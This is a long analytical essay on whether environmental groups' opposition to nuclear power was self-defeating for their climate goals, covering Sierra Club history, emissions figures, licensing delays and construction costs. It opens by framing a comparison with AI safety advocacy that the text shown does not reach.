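# Environmentalist opposition to nuclear power as a self-defeating commitment, and the comparison with AI safety

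## How environmental groups came to oppose nuclear power

Many of the large environmental organisations in North America and Europe have opposed nuclear power since the 1970s. Critics charge that this opposition kept coal and gas plants running instead of reactors, adding to the carbon emissions that the same organisations now campaign against. *Greens’ Nuclear Allergy and Its Carbon Costs*, an article in the industry trade publication Power Magazine, makes the accusation in its title. If the charge holds, the opposition was self-defeating, because it served the organisations' own goal less well than another position open to them would have. There is now a similar worry about AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. Some of its advocates call for a pause, meaning a halt or enforced slowdown in developing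 the most capable models. Some also want limits on open weights, the trained parameters of a model that its developer publishes for anyone to download, run and alter. The worry is that such demands could increase the danger that their supporters want to reduce.

### Nuclear power and the objections to it

Nuclear and coal plants both boil water to make steam that turns a turbine, but a nuclear plant gets its heat from fission instead of burning fuel. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, it releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Control rods keep this chain reaction steady by absorbing some of the neutrons. The reactor itself emits no carbon dioxide, but mining and enriching the uranium, building and dismantling the plant, and storing the waste do produce emissions.

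Life-cycle estimates count all of that. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2022) compared the main sources of electricity this way across twelve world regions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had already published its own medians, which *Open, Reproducible Per-Bidding-Zone Carbon Intensity for Nordic Power Systems* (2026) reproduces. Both sets of figures below are in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour.

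| Source of electricity | UNECE range | IPCC median |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, without carbon capture | 751–1,095 | 820 |
| Gas, without carbon capture | 403–513 | 490 |
| Solar panels | 8–83 | 48 |
| Hydropower | 6–147 | 24 |
| Offshore wind | 12–23 | 12 |
| Onshore wind | 7.8–16 | 11 |
| Nuclear | 5.1–6.4 | 12 |

UNECE's nuclear range should be treated with some caution. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, supported the update of the nuclear data, and the range is narrow partly because the model hardly varies nuclear power from region to region. But the difference between 6 and 12 grams per kilowatt-hour is small compared with coal's 820, so the effect of losing a reactor on emissions depends almost entirely on what replaces it. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time generates about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At the IPCC's median emission rates, coal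 plants generating as much electricity would emit about 6.4 million tonnes more a year than the reactor, gas plants would emit about 3.8 million tonnes more, and wind turbines would emit roughly the same amount.

Opponents have raised several objections to nuclear power over the decades. One is the risk of accidents. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, so the core of a reactor that loses its cooling water can melt and release radioactive material. Another is waste, since spent fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years. A third is weapons, because the plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and spent fuel contains plutonium that a state can separate and use in them.

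Another objection to nuclear power is its cost. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026) cites 2024 estimates from the investment bank Lazard that put electricity from a new fission plant at $142 to $222 per megawatt-hour, compared with $45 to $108 for gas, $60 to $153 for wind and $68 to $203 for solar. The wind and solar figures include the cost of backup. Nuclear's range overlaps with those of wind and solar, so new reactors are not always more expensive, though they usually are. The objection is much weaker for an existing reactor, because its owner has already paid for construction.

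### Bodega Bay, 1958–64

Conservationists at first supported nuclear power. The Sierra Club, a Californian organisation founded in 1892, spent the 1950s fighting hydroelectric dams in wild country, and reactors could provide electricity without flooding canyons. Wellock (1992) recounts in *Battle for Bodega Bay* that David Brower, the club's executive director, recommended reactors as a substitute for a dam at Echo Park in Dinosaur National Monument.

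In May 1958 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced that it was acquiring land at Bodega Head, a peninsula fifty miles north of San Francisco. Three years later it confirmed that it would build a 325-megawatt reactor there. The Sierra Club's board wanted the headland for a state park and objected to the loss of scenery. When David Pesonen, a young staff member, proposed in 1962 to attack the plant's safety instead, the club's leaders refused. Richard Leonard, a lawyer on the board, considered Pesonen an "extremist", and Brower kept quiet. The leaders were reluctant to challenge the experts of the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and licensed reactors, and Leonard in particular worried about the club's tax-exempt status. In September 1963 the directors restated their position that power plants were a menace only on shorelines "of high scenic value".

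Pesonen left the staff and ran the campaign through a separate local association, which drew in people who cared little for scenery. Fallout from weapons tests peaked in 1963, and dairy farmers feared for their milk. Other residents were angry that county supervisors had met PG&E in secret. The association released balloons to show where the plant's fallout would drift. Doris Sloan, who organised much of the local effort, later told Wellock that safety was the issue for most people at the grassroots.

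The site's geology ended the project. In August 1963 Pierre Saint-Amand, a geologist working for the association, walked through an open gate to the excavation and saw an earthquake fault cutting across it, close to the San Andreas system. The US Geological Survey judged the site unsuitable. PG&E produced an expert who disagreed, but the Atomic Energy Commission's own staff recommended against construction, and the company cancelled the plant on 30 October 1964. The movement's first important victory rested on a specific, well-supported objection to one site.

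In January 1963 Harold Bradley, a former president of the club, wrote to Brower that the club had offered reactors as the alternative to dams. He asked how strong that argument would sound when the next dam was proposed if the club now opposed reactors as dangerous. Brower replied that the safety problems meant America should "give coal a good try first". Wellock's account of the exchange does not mention carbon dioxide. Still, the critics' charge depends on what environmentalists accepted in place of nuclear power, and one of the most influential conservationists in the country was already choosing coal.

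### Diablo Canyon and the split in the Sierra Club

After Bodega, PG&E bought land in the Nipomo Dunes, on the coast of San Luis Obispo County, which the Sierra Club hoped would become part of a state park. To avoid a second public fight, the company opened talks with conservationists. William Siri, the club's president, was a biophysicist who regarded nuclear power as safe and necessary. According to Schrepfer (1992), in *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*, Siri reached a verbal understanding with PG&E's leadership that the company would spare the dunes if the club accepted a reactor at Diablo Canyon, on ranch land further up the coast.

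The board approved the exchange on 7 May 1966 by nine votes to one, with two abstentions. The resolution, reprinted in the club's *Bulletin* (Sierra Club, 1967), called the canyon "a satisfactory alternative site" for a PG&E generating station. It set conditions on marine life and the route of the power lines, and required air pollution and radiation to stay within licensed limits, which left reactor safety to the licensing authorities.

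Frederick Eissler, a schoolteacher, cast the one vote against, arguing that recommending a site amounted to approving a dangerous machine. Others objected that the board had known so little about the canyon. Kathy Jackson, a local club leader, had helped present it as a "treeless slot", though she had only walked along the coast at its mouth. Siri had flown over the area. By the *Bulletin*'s count, two directors had seen the site before the vote. Martin Litton, a director who had missed the meeting, then circulated photographs of enormous live oaks and rich tide pools, and he and Eissler won Brower over.

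The dispute soon extended to economic growth. Siri and the photographer Ansel Adams argued in the *Bulletin* that electricity use doubled every decade, and that replacing petrol cars with electric ones to clean the air would raise demand further. Brower answered at board meetings that more power would itself bring more industry and more people. Litton thought California needed no new power plants. The later charge about carbon does not fit this argument well, because a person who thinks the extra electricity is itself the harm has no reason to ask which plant should replace the reactor.

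In April 1967 the members upheld the board by 11,341 votes to 5,225. Schrepfer reads the result as a vote for the organisation's credibility more than a verdict on nuclear power. The ballot supports her reading, because the board had rewritten the dissenters' question to open with the preservation of the dunes. Brower's allies won a majority of the board in 1968, called the original decision "a mistake of principle and policy", and resolved that December to oppose the plant. In the 1969 elections the members defeated Brower's slate by about three to one and rejected the new policy. Brower, whom his opponents also accused of overspending and insubordination, resigned in May. He and several allies then founded Friends of the Earth, which made opposition to economic growth central to its programme and soon became a leader of the international campaign against reactors.

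Historians disagree about how much this quarrel explains. Wills (2000), in *Diablo Canyon, California*, quotes Stephen Fox's judgement that Diablo ended "the honeymoon between conservationists and nuclear power". But Schrepfer notes that Fox also described the dispute between Brower and the club's officers as essentially about money. The honeymoon seems to have lasted somewhat longer, since Sierra Club members sided with the Diablo agreement in both ballots and the club still declined to oppose nuclear power for several years after Brower left.

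### The turn to general opposition

Friends of the Earth acted first, sponsoring a 1971 meeting in France that called for a moratorium on nuclear power and the closure of all reactors until someone could prove them safe and find a way to isolate the waste for about 1,000 years. In 1972 Brower told the Sierra Club's board that the waste would last half a million years, but the board voted twice that year not to oppose nuclear power. It also took no position on a California ballot measure that would have stopped new plants for five years.

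New evidence about reactors changed its position. At Atomic Energy Commission safety hearings in 1972 and 1973, a coalition of sixty environmental groups, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, challenged the emergency core cooling system, which floods a reactor with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. The commission's assurances about the system turned out to rest on computer models that nobody had tested in an operating plant. Then, in November 1973, the *Los Angeles Times* reported a fault on the seabed about two and a half miles from the half-built reactors at Diablo Canyon. Geologists judged the fault capable of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, but PG&E had designed the plant for 6.75.

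Early in 1974 the Sierra Club's board voted to oppose new reactors, and the Wilderness Society came out against additional plants the same year. Schrepfer contrasts Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power immediately and on moral grounds, with the Sierra Club, which came to oppose it gradually as problems came to light. This contrast is evidence against dismissing the opposition as mere prejudice. Given what the board knew in 1974, it was reasonable to doubt what the regulator said.

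### Mass protest and the three accidents

By then the opposition was spreading from committee rooms to construction sites, and in West Germany it went on to enter parliament.

- **February 1975:** Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany. They held it for about nine months, and the reactor never went up.
- **30 April 1977:** The Clamshell Alliance, which had staged smaller actions the year before, led some 2,000 people onto the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Police arrested more than 1,400 of them.
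- **August 1977:** The Abalone Alliance, which took Wyhl as its model, began its protests at Diablo Canyon. Carlsson, in *Anti-Nuclear, Anti-War Politics in the 1970s-80s*, a participant's account, gives 1,500 people and 47 arrests.
- **28 March 1979:** A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. In May the Sierra Club finally withdrew its acceptance of the Diablo Canyon plant.
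- **January 1980:** West German activists, many of them from the campaigns against reactors, founded the Greens as a national party. It entered the federal parliament in March 1983.
- **September 1981:** A two-week blockade of Diablo Canyon ended with 1,900 arrests.
- **26 April 1986:** A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread fallout across much of Europe.
- **11 March 2011:** An earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

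The accidents brought the movement more supporters and greater urgency, but they did not start it. The Sierra Club voted against new reactors five years before Three Mile Island. Despite the opposition, the first Diablo Canyon reactor opened in 1985 and the second the following year. In its application in the late 1960s, PG&E had estimated that a one-million-kilowatt plant would cost $188.4 million. The finished plant, with 2.2 million kilowatts, cost $5.6 billion. The overrun was enormous even allowing for the inflation of the 1970s, and it turned cost from an argument for nuclear power into an argument against it. In 1966 PG&E had boasted that nuclear power was much cheaper than fossil fuel, and a Sierra Club committee had agreed.

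### When climate change became the priority

Fighting climate change gradually became a central goal of these groups. Scientists had warned of warming for decades, but it became a prominent political issue only in 1988, when James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a US Senate committee that it had already begun. Environmental groups formed the international Climate Action Network the next year. Dawid (2016), in *Shuttering of Illinois Nuke Plants Cause Enviro Groups to Rethink Opposition*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that still described the shift towards climate as under way, and as a reason some groups were softening their opposition to nuclear power.

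The opposition thus came first, by about fourteen years counting from 1974 to 1988. It would be unfair to blame the directors of 1974 for neglecting a goal their organisations had not yet adopted. The groups of the 1990s and after have less of an excuse, since they had to decide whether an inherited position still served them. Many decided that it did, and gave reasons that fitted the new goal. In November 2008 nearly 300 groups rejected nuclear power as an answer to global warming. In their statement, published by Friends of the Earth (2008), the director of the Sierra Club's Global Warming and Energy Program claimed that clean energy could cut seven times as much greenhouse gas as new reactors for the same price. When Hansen later argued for nuclear power, Jim Riccio of Greenpeace USA replied, in The Hill's *Greens dispute climate scientists on nuclear power*, that climate solutions had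 to be "fast, affordable, and safe" and that nuclear power was none of these.

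## What makes a commitment self-defeating

Hansen and Riccio disagreed about whether nuclear power was a good way to cut emissions. A group can be wrong about that without defeating its own purpose, because its campaign may have changed nothing, or the group may have cared more about something else. A position is self-defeating if it serves its holders' own goal worse than an alternative would, so critics of the environmental groups have to say which goal and which alternative they mean.

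### The goal and the alternative

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examines theories that give people aims, such as the theory that each person should make his own life go as well as possible. He calls a theory directly self-defeating for an individual if someone who successfully follows it is certain to achieve its aims less well than if he had not. It is indirectly self-defeating if someone who tries to achieve its aims will, on the whole, achieve them less well. A theory that gives everyone the same aim cannot be directly self-defeating, because following it successfully means doing whatever serves that aim best.

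Cutting emissions is a shared aim of this kind. An organisation that actually did whatever cut emissions most could not raise them by doing so, so the critics must be accusing the groups of choosing a bad means. Parfit mentions such cases only to set them aside. His example is a man who steals whenever he believes he will get away with it, and keeps getting caught. Parfit blames the thief, not the theory he was trying to follow. Similarly, if opposing reactors raised emissions, the groups have a reason to change their position on reactors but no reason to doubt their goal.

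Parfit is more interested in dispositions. A driver whose car has broken down in the desert offers a stranger a reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. The stranger can tell that the driver never acts against his own interest, so he doesn't believe the promise and leaves the driver there. The driver's disposition has harmed him even though he never chose the worse of two options. A group could use the reverse argument to defend an absolute stand against nuclear power. Its refusal to bargain reactor by reactor might win it members and money that it then uses to fight coal. One campaign that raised emissions would not then prove the whole position self-defeating, because Parfit judges self-defeat "on the whole", and for certain people during certain periods.

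Groups can also defeat their aims collectively. Suppose ten counties each refuse a reactor, and the region burns coal instead, with smoke drifting over all of them. Each county is better off refusing, whatever the other nine do, because it avoids the local risk. Yet all ten may be worse off than if each had accepted a reactor. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Parfit classes as direct collective self-defeat. No county need have made a mistake. Local campaigns like the one at Bodega Bay might fit this pattern. A national organisation has less excuse, because it can consider all ten counties at once.

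An organisation's opposition to nuclear power is more fairly judged against what would have happened if it had kept quiet about reactors and done everything else as before. Almost everything an organisation does looks self-defeating when compared with the best campaign anyone could have devised. Any group could have stayed silent, but promoting nuclear power, as William Siri wanted the Sierra Club to do, required a confidence in reactors that many members lacked.

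### Costly, ineffective and mistaken positions

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a useful way to distinguish self-defeat from related problems. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman 1988), a lecture that grew into his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), sorts the standard objections to reform since the French Revolution into three theses. According to the perversity thesis, a reform moves society in the opposite direction from the one its supporters intended. According to the futility thesis, it changes nothing important. According to the jeopardy thesis, it may be desirable in itself but endangers some older achievement.

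Only perversity amounts to self-defeat. Futility matches an ineffective position. A group that campaigns against a reactor which the utility is about to cancel for lack of money has wasted its effort, but it has not increased carbon emissions. Jeopardy is a trade-off, in which people give up some of one good thing to get more of another. A group may also lose donors over a stand, or the tax-exempt status that Richard Leonard worried about, and still advance its goal.

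Hirschman points out that it is difficult to argue perversity and futility at the same time, so different critics usually make the two arguments. In the nuclear debate, the futility argument helps defend environmental groups, because if high costs would have stopped the reactors anyway, the groups cannot have raised emissions by stopping them. A critic cannot consistently claim, about the same reactor, that the environmental movement was powerless and that it is to blame for decades of coal.

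Errors that only hindsight reveals are harder to classify. Parfit distinguishes the act that would turn out best from the act that is best given what a person believes or ought to believe, and he judges blame by the second standard. Imagine a rescuer who can go east and save 30 people for certain, or go west with a one in four chance of saving 100 and a three in four chance of saving 20. He should go west, because that saves 40 people on average. If he then saves only 20, he will have saved ten fewer than he could have, but he will have done nothing wrong. A group that opposed reactors on the best evidence of its day, and turned out to be mistaken, likewise did nothing wrong. Its opposition set back its own goal, but calling that opposition a self-defeating *commitment* also implies that the group kept to it after the evidence had changed.

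Why people fail to foresee a result affects how far they should be excused. The sociologist Robert Merton listed several reasons in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). One is ignorance, and another is assuming that what worked before will work again. People may also want an immediate result so badly that they do not look past it, or feel that their values oblige them to act whatever follows. Merton illustrated this last reason with the Protestant ethic, whose hard work and thrift produced wealth that weakened its asceticism. Ignorance is a good excuse when nobody had the knowledge. The other reasons excuse people much less, because they could have looked and did not.

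### Why the charge deserves some suspicion

Hirschman argued both that opponents of reform constantly allege perverse effects and that such effects are much rarer than the allegations. According to most local accounts, a 1936 land reform in Colombia backfired because landowners responded by evicting their tenants. Hirschman studied the historical record and concluded that the law had been useful in several ways and that its critics had defamed it. He also suspected that analysts enjoy finding perverse effects because the discovery makes everyone else look blind.

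In his view, side effects usually reduce a benefit without eliminating it. Seat belts may make some drivers careless and cause a few accidents, but they are very unlikely to raise total deaths. Policymakers also tend to notice and correct measures that backfire, at least when they make decisions in small, repeated steps.

This is a good reason to ask critics of the environmental movement for numbers, but it is a weaker defence of the movement than it might seem. Seat belts save lives directly, and the carelessness offsets only part of the gain. Opposing a reactor has no comparable direct benefit for the climate, because a reactor emits so little, so any real climate benefit has to be indirect. Decisions about power stations are also not small, repeated steps, since a utility that builds a coal plant instead of a reactor may run it for decades. Hirschman's scepticism applies better when the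 goal is to prevent reactor accidents, because having fewer reactors serves that goal directly.

### Three test cases

A group that opposed reactors in 1974 because it feared accidents and radioactive waste had no climate goal to defeat. Its position might still have been self-defeating if the group also wanted less smog and the utility built a coal plant instead. Once the group adopts a climate goal, its later actions can be self-defeating, such as campaigning to close a working reactor. It may also have reason to regret the 1970s coal plant if that plant is still running.

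A second group opposes nuclear power mainly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If its campaigns raise emissions, it has made a trade-off, and critics who think it ranks the dangers wrongly disagree with its priorities. To show that the group is defeating its own goal, they would need evidence that its campaigns made the spread of weapons more likely, for instance because a country that was refused a reactor by one supplier bought one from another with weaker safeguards. Any organisation could escape the charge of self-defeat by announcing afterwards that its real goal was something else, so what it told its members and spent its money on before the argument began is a better guide to its goal.

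The third group fights both reactors and coal, and it can fairly object that it never wanted coal as the substitute. But its preference doesn't determine what the utility builds. Suppose the group succeeds in closing one reactor and one coal plant, each generating as much electricity as the 1,000-megawatt reactor considered earlier. If gas replaces both, then at the IPCC's median emission rates, closing the coal plant saves about 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year and closing the reactor adds about 3.8 million, so emissions rise by 1.2 million tonnes. If wind replaces both, emissions fall by about 6.4 million tonnes a year, practically all of it from closing the coal plant.

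### Counting the carbon from one reactor

A simple formula puts these considerations together:

*carbon attributable to the opposition = causal share × electricity lost × (emissions of the substitute − emissions of nuclear) − emissions the opposition saved indirectly*

The causal share is the fraction of the lost output that the reactor would have produced if the groups had not opposed it. It does not measure blame, and the shares of different causes need not add up to 100 per cent. If the groups' lawsuit and a cost overrun would each have stopped a project alone, the project would have failed without the lawsuit, so the groups' share is zero. If it took both to stop the project, removing either would have saved it, so each has a share of 100 per cent. When nobody can be sure, a share of 50 per cent can represent an even chance that the plant would have run without the opposition. If the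 groups only delayed a reactor, the lost output is what it would have generated during the delay.

The table shows this calculation for the same 1,000-megawatt reactor, which generates 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The calculation uses the IPCC's median rates and does not deduct indirect savings.

| Substitute | Emissions above nuclear (g/kWh) | Whole reactor (million tonnes a year) | Causal share of 10% | Causal share of 50% |
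|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 808 | 6.4 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| Gas | 478 | 3.8 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| Solar panels | 36 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Onshore wind | −1 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The result depends mostly on what replaced nuclear power and how much the groups influenced the decisions. It is 0.38 million tonnes a year if their influence was minor and gas was the replacement, but more than eight times that if they changed half the decisions and coal was the replacement. If wind replaced nuclear, the extent of their influence hardly matters.

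Counting nuclear power's own emissions makes little difference. *The greenhouse gas emissions of nuclear energy*, a life-cycle study of a European pressurised reactor, estimates them at about 17 to 35 grams per kilowatt-hour, depending on the method. At 35 grams, the extra emissions from replacing a whole reactor with coal fall from 6.4 to 6.2 million tonnes. At 110 grams, the highest estimate in the IPCC's range, which *Life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions of energy sources* reproduces, they fall to 5.6 million.

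The gas row is much less certain, because natural gas is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and some of it leaks before anyone burns it. The Congressional Research Service's *Life-Cycle Greenhouse Gas Assessment of Coal and Natural Gas* (2015) found that with leakage of 2 to 4 per cent, gas plants may be about as bad as coal plants in the short term. The gas row would then move up towards the coal row.

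These figures cover a single year, and multiplying them by a reactor's lifetime assumes that the substitute never changes. With a causal share of 50 per cent, forty years of coal come to about 127 million tonnes. If wind replaces the coal after twenty years, the total is about half that.

The indirect savings are the hardest term to estimate. They could include wind farms that exist because anti-nuclear campaigners won subsidies for them, or coal plants that a utility never built because the same campaigners persuaded a regulator that demand would grow more slowly. To cancel out half the responsibility for a reactor lost to coal, the opposition would have had to bring about enough wind power to displace coal generation equal to about half the reactor's output. Only wind power that nobody would have built otherwise would count, so the condition is demanding, though not absurd.

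### The premises of the charge

For a group that has cutting emissions among its main goals, the charge of self-defeat rests on four premises:

1. The group's opposition reduced the amount of nuclear electricity, by stopping reactors, closing them or delaying them.
2. Much dirtier sources, in practice coal or gas, made up for a good part of the loss.
3. The opposition did not bring about an offsetting cut in emissions as large as the increase.
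4. The group held to its position after it had good evidence that the position was raising emissions.

The formula covers the first three, and if any of them fails, there is no net harm to the climate. The fourth distinguishes a commitment from a bet that went wrong, and emissions data cannot establish it. An argument that AI safety advocates are repeating the mistake needs a counterpart to each of the four.

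The premises also have to be true of the same group over the same years. The critic has to show that the group was still keeping nuclear electricity off the grid and raising emissions when it had reason to know better. It isn't enough to cite emissions from a coal plant that replaced a reactor in 1978 and a 2008 press release in which the group stubbornly held to its position.

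## Whether the opposition stopped reactors from being built

American utilities filed 40 applications to build reactors in 1974, nine in 1975, four in 1976 and one in 1977, according to Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, a study of federal licensing written soon after the accident at Three Mile Island. The drop came just after the Sierra Club and other groups turned against nuclear power, but also just after the 1973 oil embargo, which upset the utilities' plans for other reasons. How much of the drop the opposition caused depends on how many of the missing reactors would have run if the groups hadn't opposed nuclear power.

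### Lawsuits and licensing hearings

The groups' most important victory in court concerned procedure. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. The Atomic Energy Commission didn't issue its rules under the Act until December 1970, and those rules barred anyone from raising environmental issues other than radiation in cases opened before 4 March 1971. The commission argued that the delay allowed an orderly transition and avoided holding up plants the country urgently needed (Environmental Law Reporter, 1971).

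Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, which Baltimore Gas and Electric was building on Chesapeake Bay, sued the commission and won. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) established that courts could make agencies follow the procedures in the Act. It required the commission to conduct environmental reviews of every plant that was operating, under construction or waiting for a permit. According to Cohen, this created an enormous backlog, which led Congress to allow temporary operating licences without a review for about a year from June 1972.

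Despite the ruling, the Calvert Cliffs plant began generating electricity in 1975. The ruling did not delay other plants for long. In Cohen's sample of cases, construction permits fell from eight in 1970 to four in 1971, then rose to nine in 1972 and eleven in 1973.

Opponents could also take part in a plant's licensing hearing as "intervenors". Doing this properly required lawyers and expert witnesses, and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Cohen studied 116 reactor units whose owners applied for permits between 1966 and 1974. Of the 92 cases that ended before 1977, a third had well-funded intervenors and 18 per cent were uncontested. She recorded what the licensing boards did with each kind of objection and used a regression to estimate how many months each kind added to a case, allowing for the year of application.

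| Subject of the objection | Times raised | Rejected or deferred | Months added (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the environmental review | 25 | 21 | 6.4 (3.4) |
| Environmental effects, such as warm cooling water | 22 | 14 | −2.2 (2.9) |
| Safety in normal operation | 24 | 20 | 0.5 (3.3) |
| Accidents | 18 | 18 | 11.2 (3.5) |
| Quality control, evacuation and security | 14 | 14 | 7.1 (3.2) |
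| Conduct of the hearing | 40 | 21 | −3.7 (2.9) |

The intervenors won a major concession on only five of these 143 objections. Objections about accidents lengthened cases, but complaints about the conduct of the hearing, which look most like deliberate obstruction, did not. The boards ruled out every objection about accidents as a matter for general regulations. Cohen concludes that licensing took so long mainly because the regulator was unsure how safe reactors were. Her regression cannot show how long the same cases would have taken without intervenors, and intervenors may have objected about accidents at the plants that already worried the staff. Still, her results are hard to reconcile with the idea that lawyers were delaying sound projects on technicalities.

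Permit delays also added less to construction costs than one might expect. The average wait for a permit rose from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to 37.7 months for those filed in 1970. According to Cohen, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that each month's delay added about a third of one per cent to construction costs, while other estimates were about twice as high. The extra 25 months would have added roughly 8 to 16 per cent. That is a real burden, but the groups were responsible for only part of it, because the commission was also struggling with a surge of applications. The wait had fallen to 27 months for applications filed in 1973, just before new applications all but stopped.

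Lawsuits over one plant could slow down others. Nobody intervened against the Tennessee Valley Authority's 1974 application for its Hartsville plant, but the permit still took 32 months. Federal auditors judged that about seven of those months were unnecessary. They blamed slow paperwork, a late hearing, and a court ruling that suspended all permits for about three months. The ruling came in lawsuits over other plants.

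State governments also became an obstacle, although licensing was formally a federal matter. Benson, in *Three Essays on the Political Economy of Nuclear Power*, found that licensing took longer when states intervened in the 1970s, but not before then. He doesn't claim that the intervention caused the delay. He also found that reactors that waited longer for an operating licence went on to have fewer minor safety incidents, so some of the waiting may have made the reactors safer.

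### Safety rules and the cost of construction

The groups probably had more influence through general safety rules than through individual hearings. Cohen credits their many interventions on emergency cooling with helping to shape regulations that applied to every commercial reactor. Consolidated Edison shut its Indian Point 1 reactor because it did not want to pay for the equipment the regulations required.

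In the early 1970s an American reactor cost $1–2 to build for each watt of capacity. By the late 1980s the figure was $4–10, at 2020 prices and leaving out interest, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse*. Engineers normally expect the cost of a unit to fall as more are built. The learning rate is the percentage saved each time the total built doubles. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated this rate at minus 115 per cent for 107 American plants, which means that costs slightly more than doubled each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled.

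Costs rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest, so the increase can't be explained only by utilities switching to new designs before they had practice with the old ones. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, accounted for 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 for a plant with one particular Westinghouse reactor.

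Eash-Gates and colleagues explain this using a 1988 account from a Department of Energy database, which lists the spread of safety regulations, design changes in the middle of construction, work that crews had to redo, and managers' preoccupation with inspections, which lowered morale. Most of these causes involve regulation, but some also reflect poor management, since many builders started work before the engineers had finished the drawings. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulations explain only part of the increase.

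Regulators had their own reasons to tighten the rules. A member of the licensing staff told Cohen that "we know more about what can go wrong" because the staff had more experience with working reactors. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 led to new fire systems, and Three Mile Island led to many more changes. If, for example, regulation caused half of the rise in cost and the groups caused a quarter of the regulation, the groups would have caused an eighth of the rise. Nobody has measured either fraction, but a critic who blames the groups for the whole rise has to assume both are close to one.

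### The dispute over international costs

Scholars disagree about whether the American experience was typical. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for U.S. nuclear plants, 1970–2005* (2007), Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman calculated the cost of electricity as it left each plant, including the interest that utilities paid during construction. They left out the early demonstration reactors and the "turnkey" plants that manufacturers sold at a fixed price in the 1960s. Costs in their data rose before and after Three Mile Island.

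Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, added those early plants back into the data. They collected the cost histories of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all the reactors ever built. They used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in one night. They found that costs rose much less in many other countries than in the United States, and sometimes fell, and concluded from this that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

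In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected to nearly every step of that paper's argument. They argued that overnight costs hide the effect of delay, one of the main things in dispute. They also said the French figures omitted interest and €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, and so came to €73 billion instead of €106 billion. They wrote that costs in the modern era clearly fell only in South Korea, where the figures came from the national utility and had not been independently audited. They added that the prices of small reactors from the 1950s are a poor guide to those of large ones built after 1970.

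Koomey and colleagues are more convincing about interest and about the early plants. But their criticism does not show that every country's costs had to rise as steeply as America's, and the gap between countries needs explaining. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how China has restrained its costs and suggests that other countries could learn from its domestic supply chains and from stronger regulation. If so, strict rules need not make reactors unaffordable. Rules that change during construction are more damaging, because they force builders to tear out finished work.

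The best evidence for this comes from plants that were under construction in March 1979, when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports Lovering's finding that their median overnight cost was 2.8 times that of plants finished before the accident, and that they took 2.2 times as long to build. Most of that increase was probably due to the accident rather than the campaigns, since regulators could hardly have ignored a partial meltdown. The Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where Lovering worked, goes further in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* and claims that the United States stopped building plants as a result. But utilities had almost stopped applying for permits two years before the accident, and 40 per cent of all American cancellations had already happened, according to Koomey and colleagues.

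### Slower demand and dearer money

Slower growth in demand explains the timing better. Siri and Adams had cited electricity use doubling every decade, which is growth of about 7 per cent a year. A reactor took ten to twelve years to plan and build, so a utility had to forecast demand that far ahead. Over twelve years, demand would rise by 125 per cent at 7 per cent annual growth but by only 43 per cent at 3 per cent, about a third of the expected increase. After the oil embargo, demand stopped following the utilities' forecasts. Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of economic growth, oil prices*, found that builders across countries finished reactors faster when economic growth was stronger.

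At a hearing on the Nine Mile Point 2 reactor in New York State, for example, the Environmental Defense Fund argued that energy conservation might make the plant unnecessary. The licensing board heard the evidence but approved the plant, reasoning that the owner, Niagara Mohawk, could use it to replace older plants if demand fell short. Shortly afterwards, the company postponed the reactor by a year because demand had fallen unexpectedly.

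The earlier boom had also been partly artificial. The turnkey plants made nuclear power look cheaper than it was, and manufacturers may have lost as much as $1 billion on them. From 1966, utilities bore the risk of cost overruns themselves. Many of the reactors that forecasters expected around 1970 would therefore have been unprofitable whatever environmental groups did.

High interest rates raised the cost of reactors further, especially when construction was slow. The rate that American banks charged their best customers reached 12 per cent in 1974 and passed 20 per cent in 1980. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over six years of construction and borrows at 5 per cent, compounded continuously, interest adds 17 per cent to the cost of the plant. If construction takes twelve years, interest adds 37 per cent. When the rate is 12 per cent, interest adds 46 per cent over six years and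 124 per cent over twelve.

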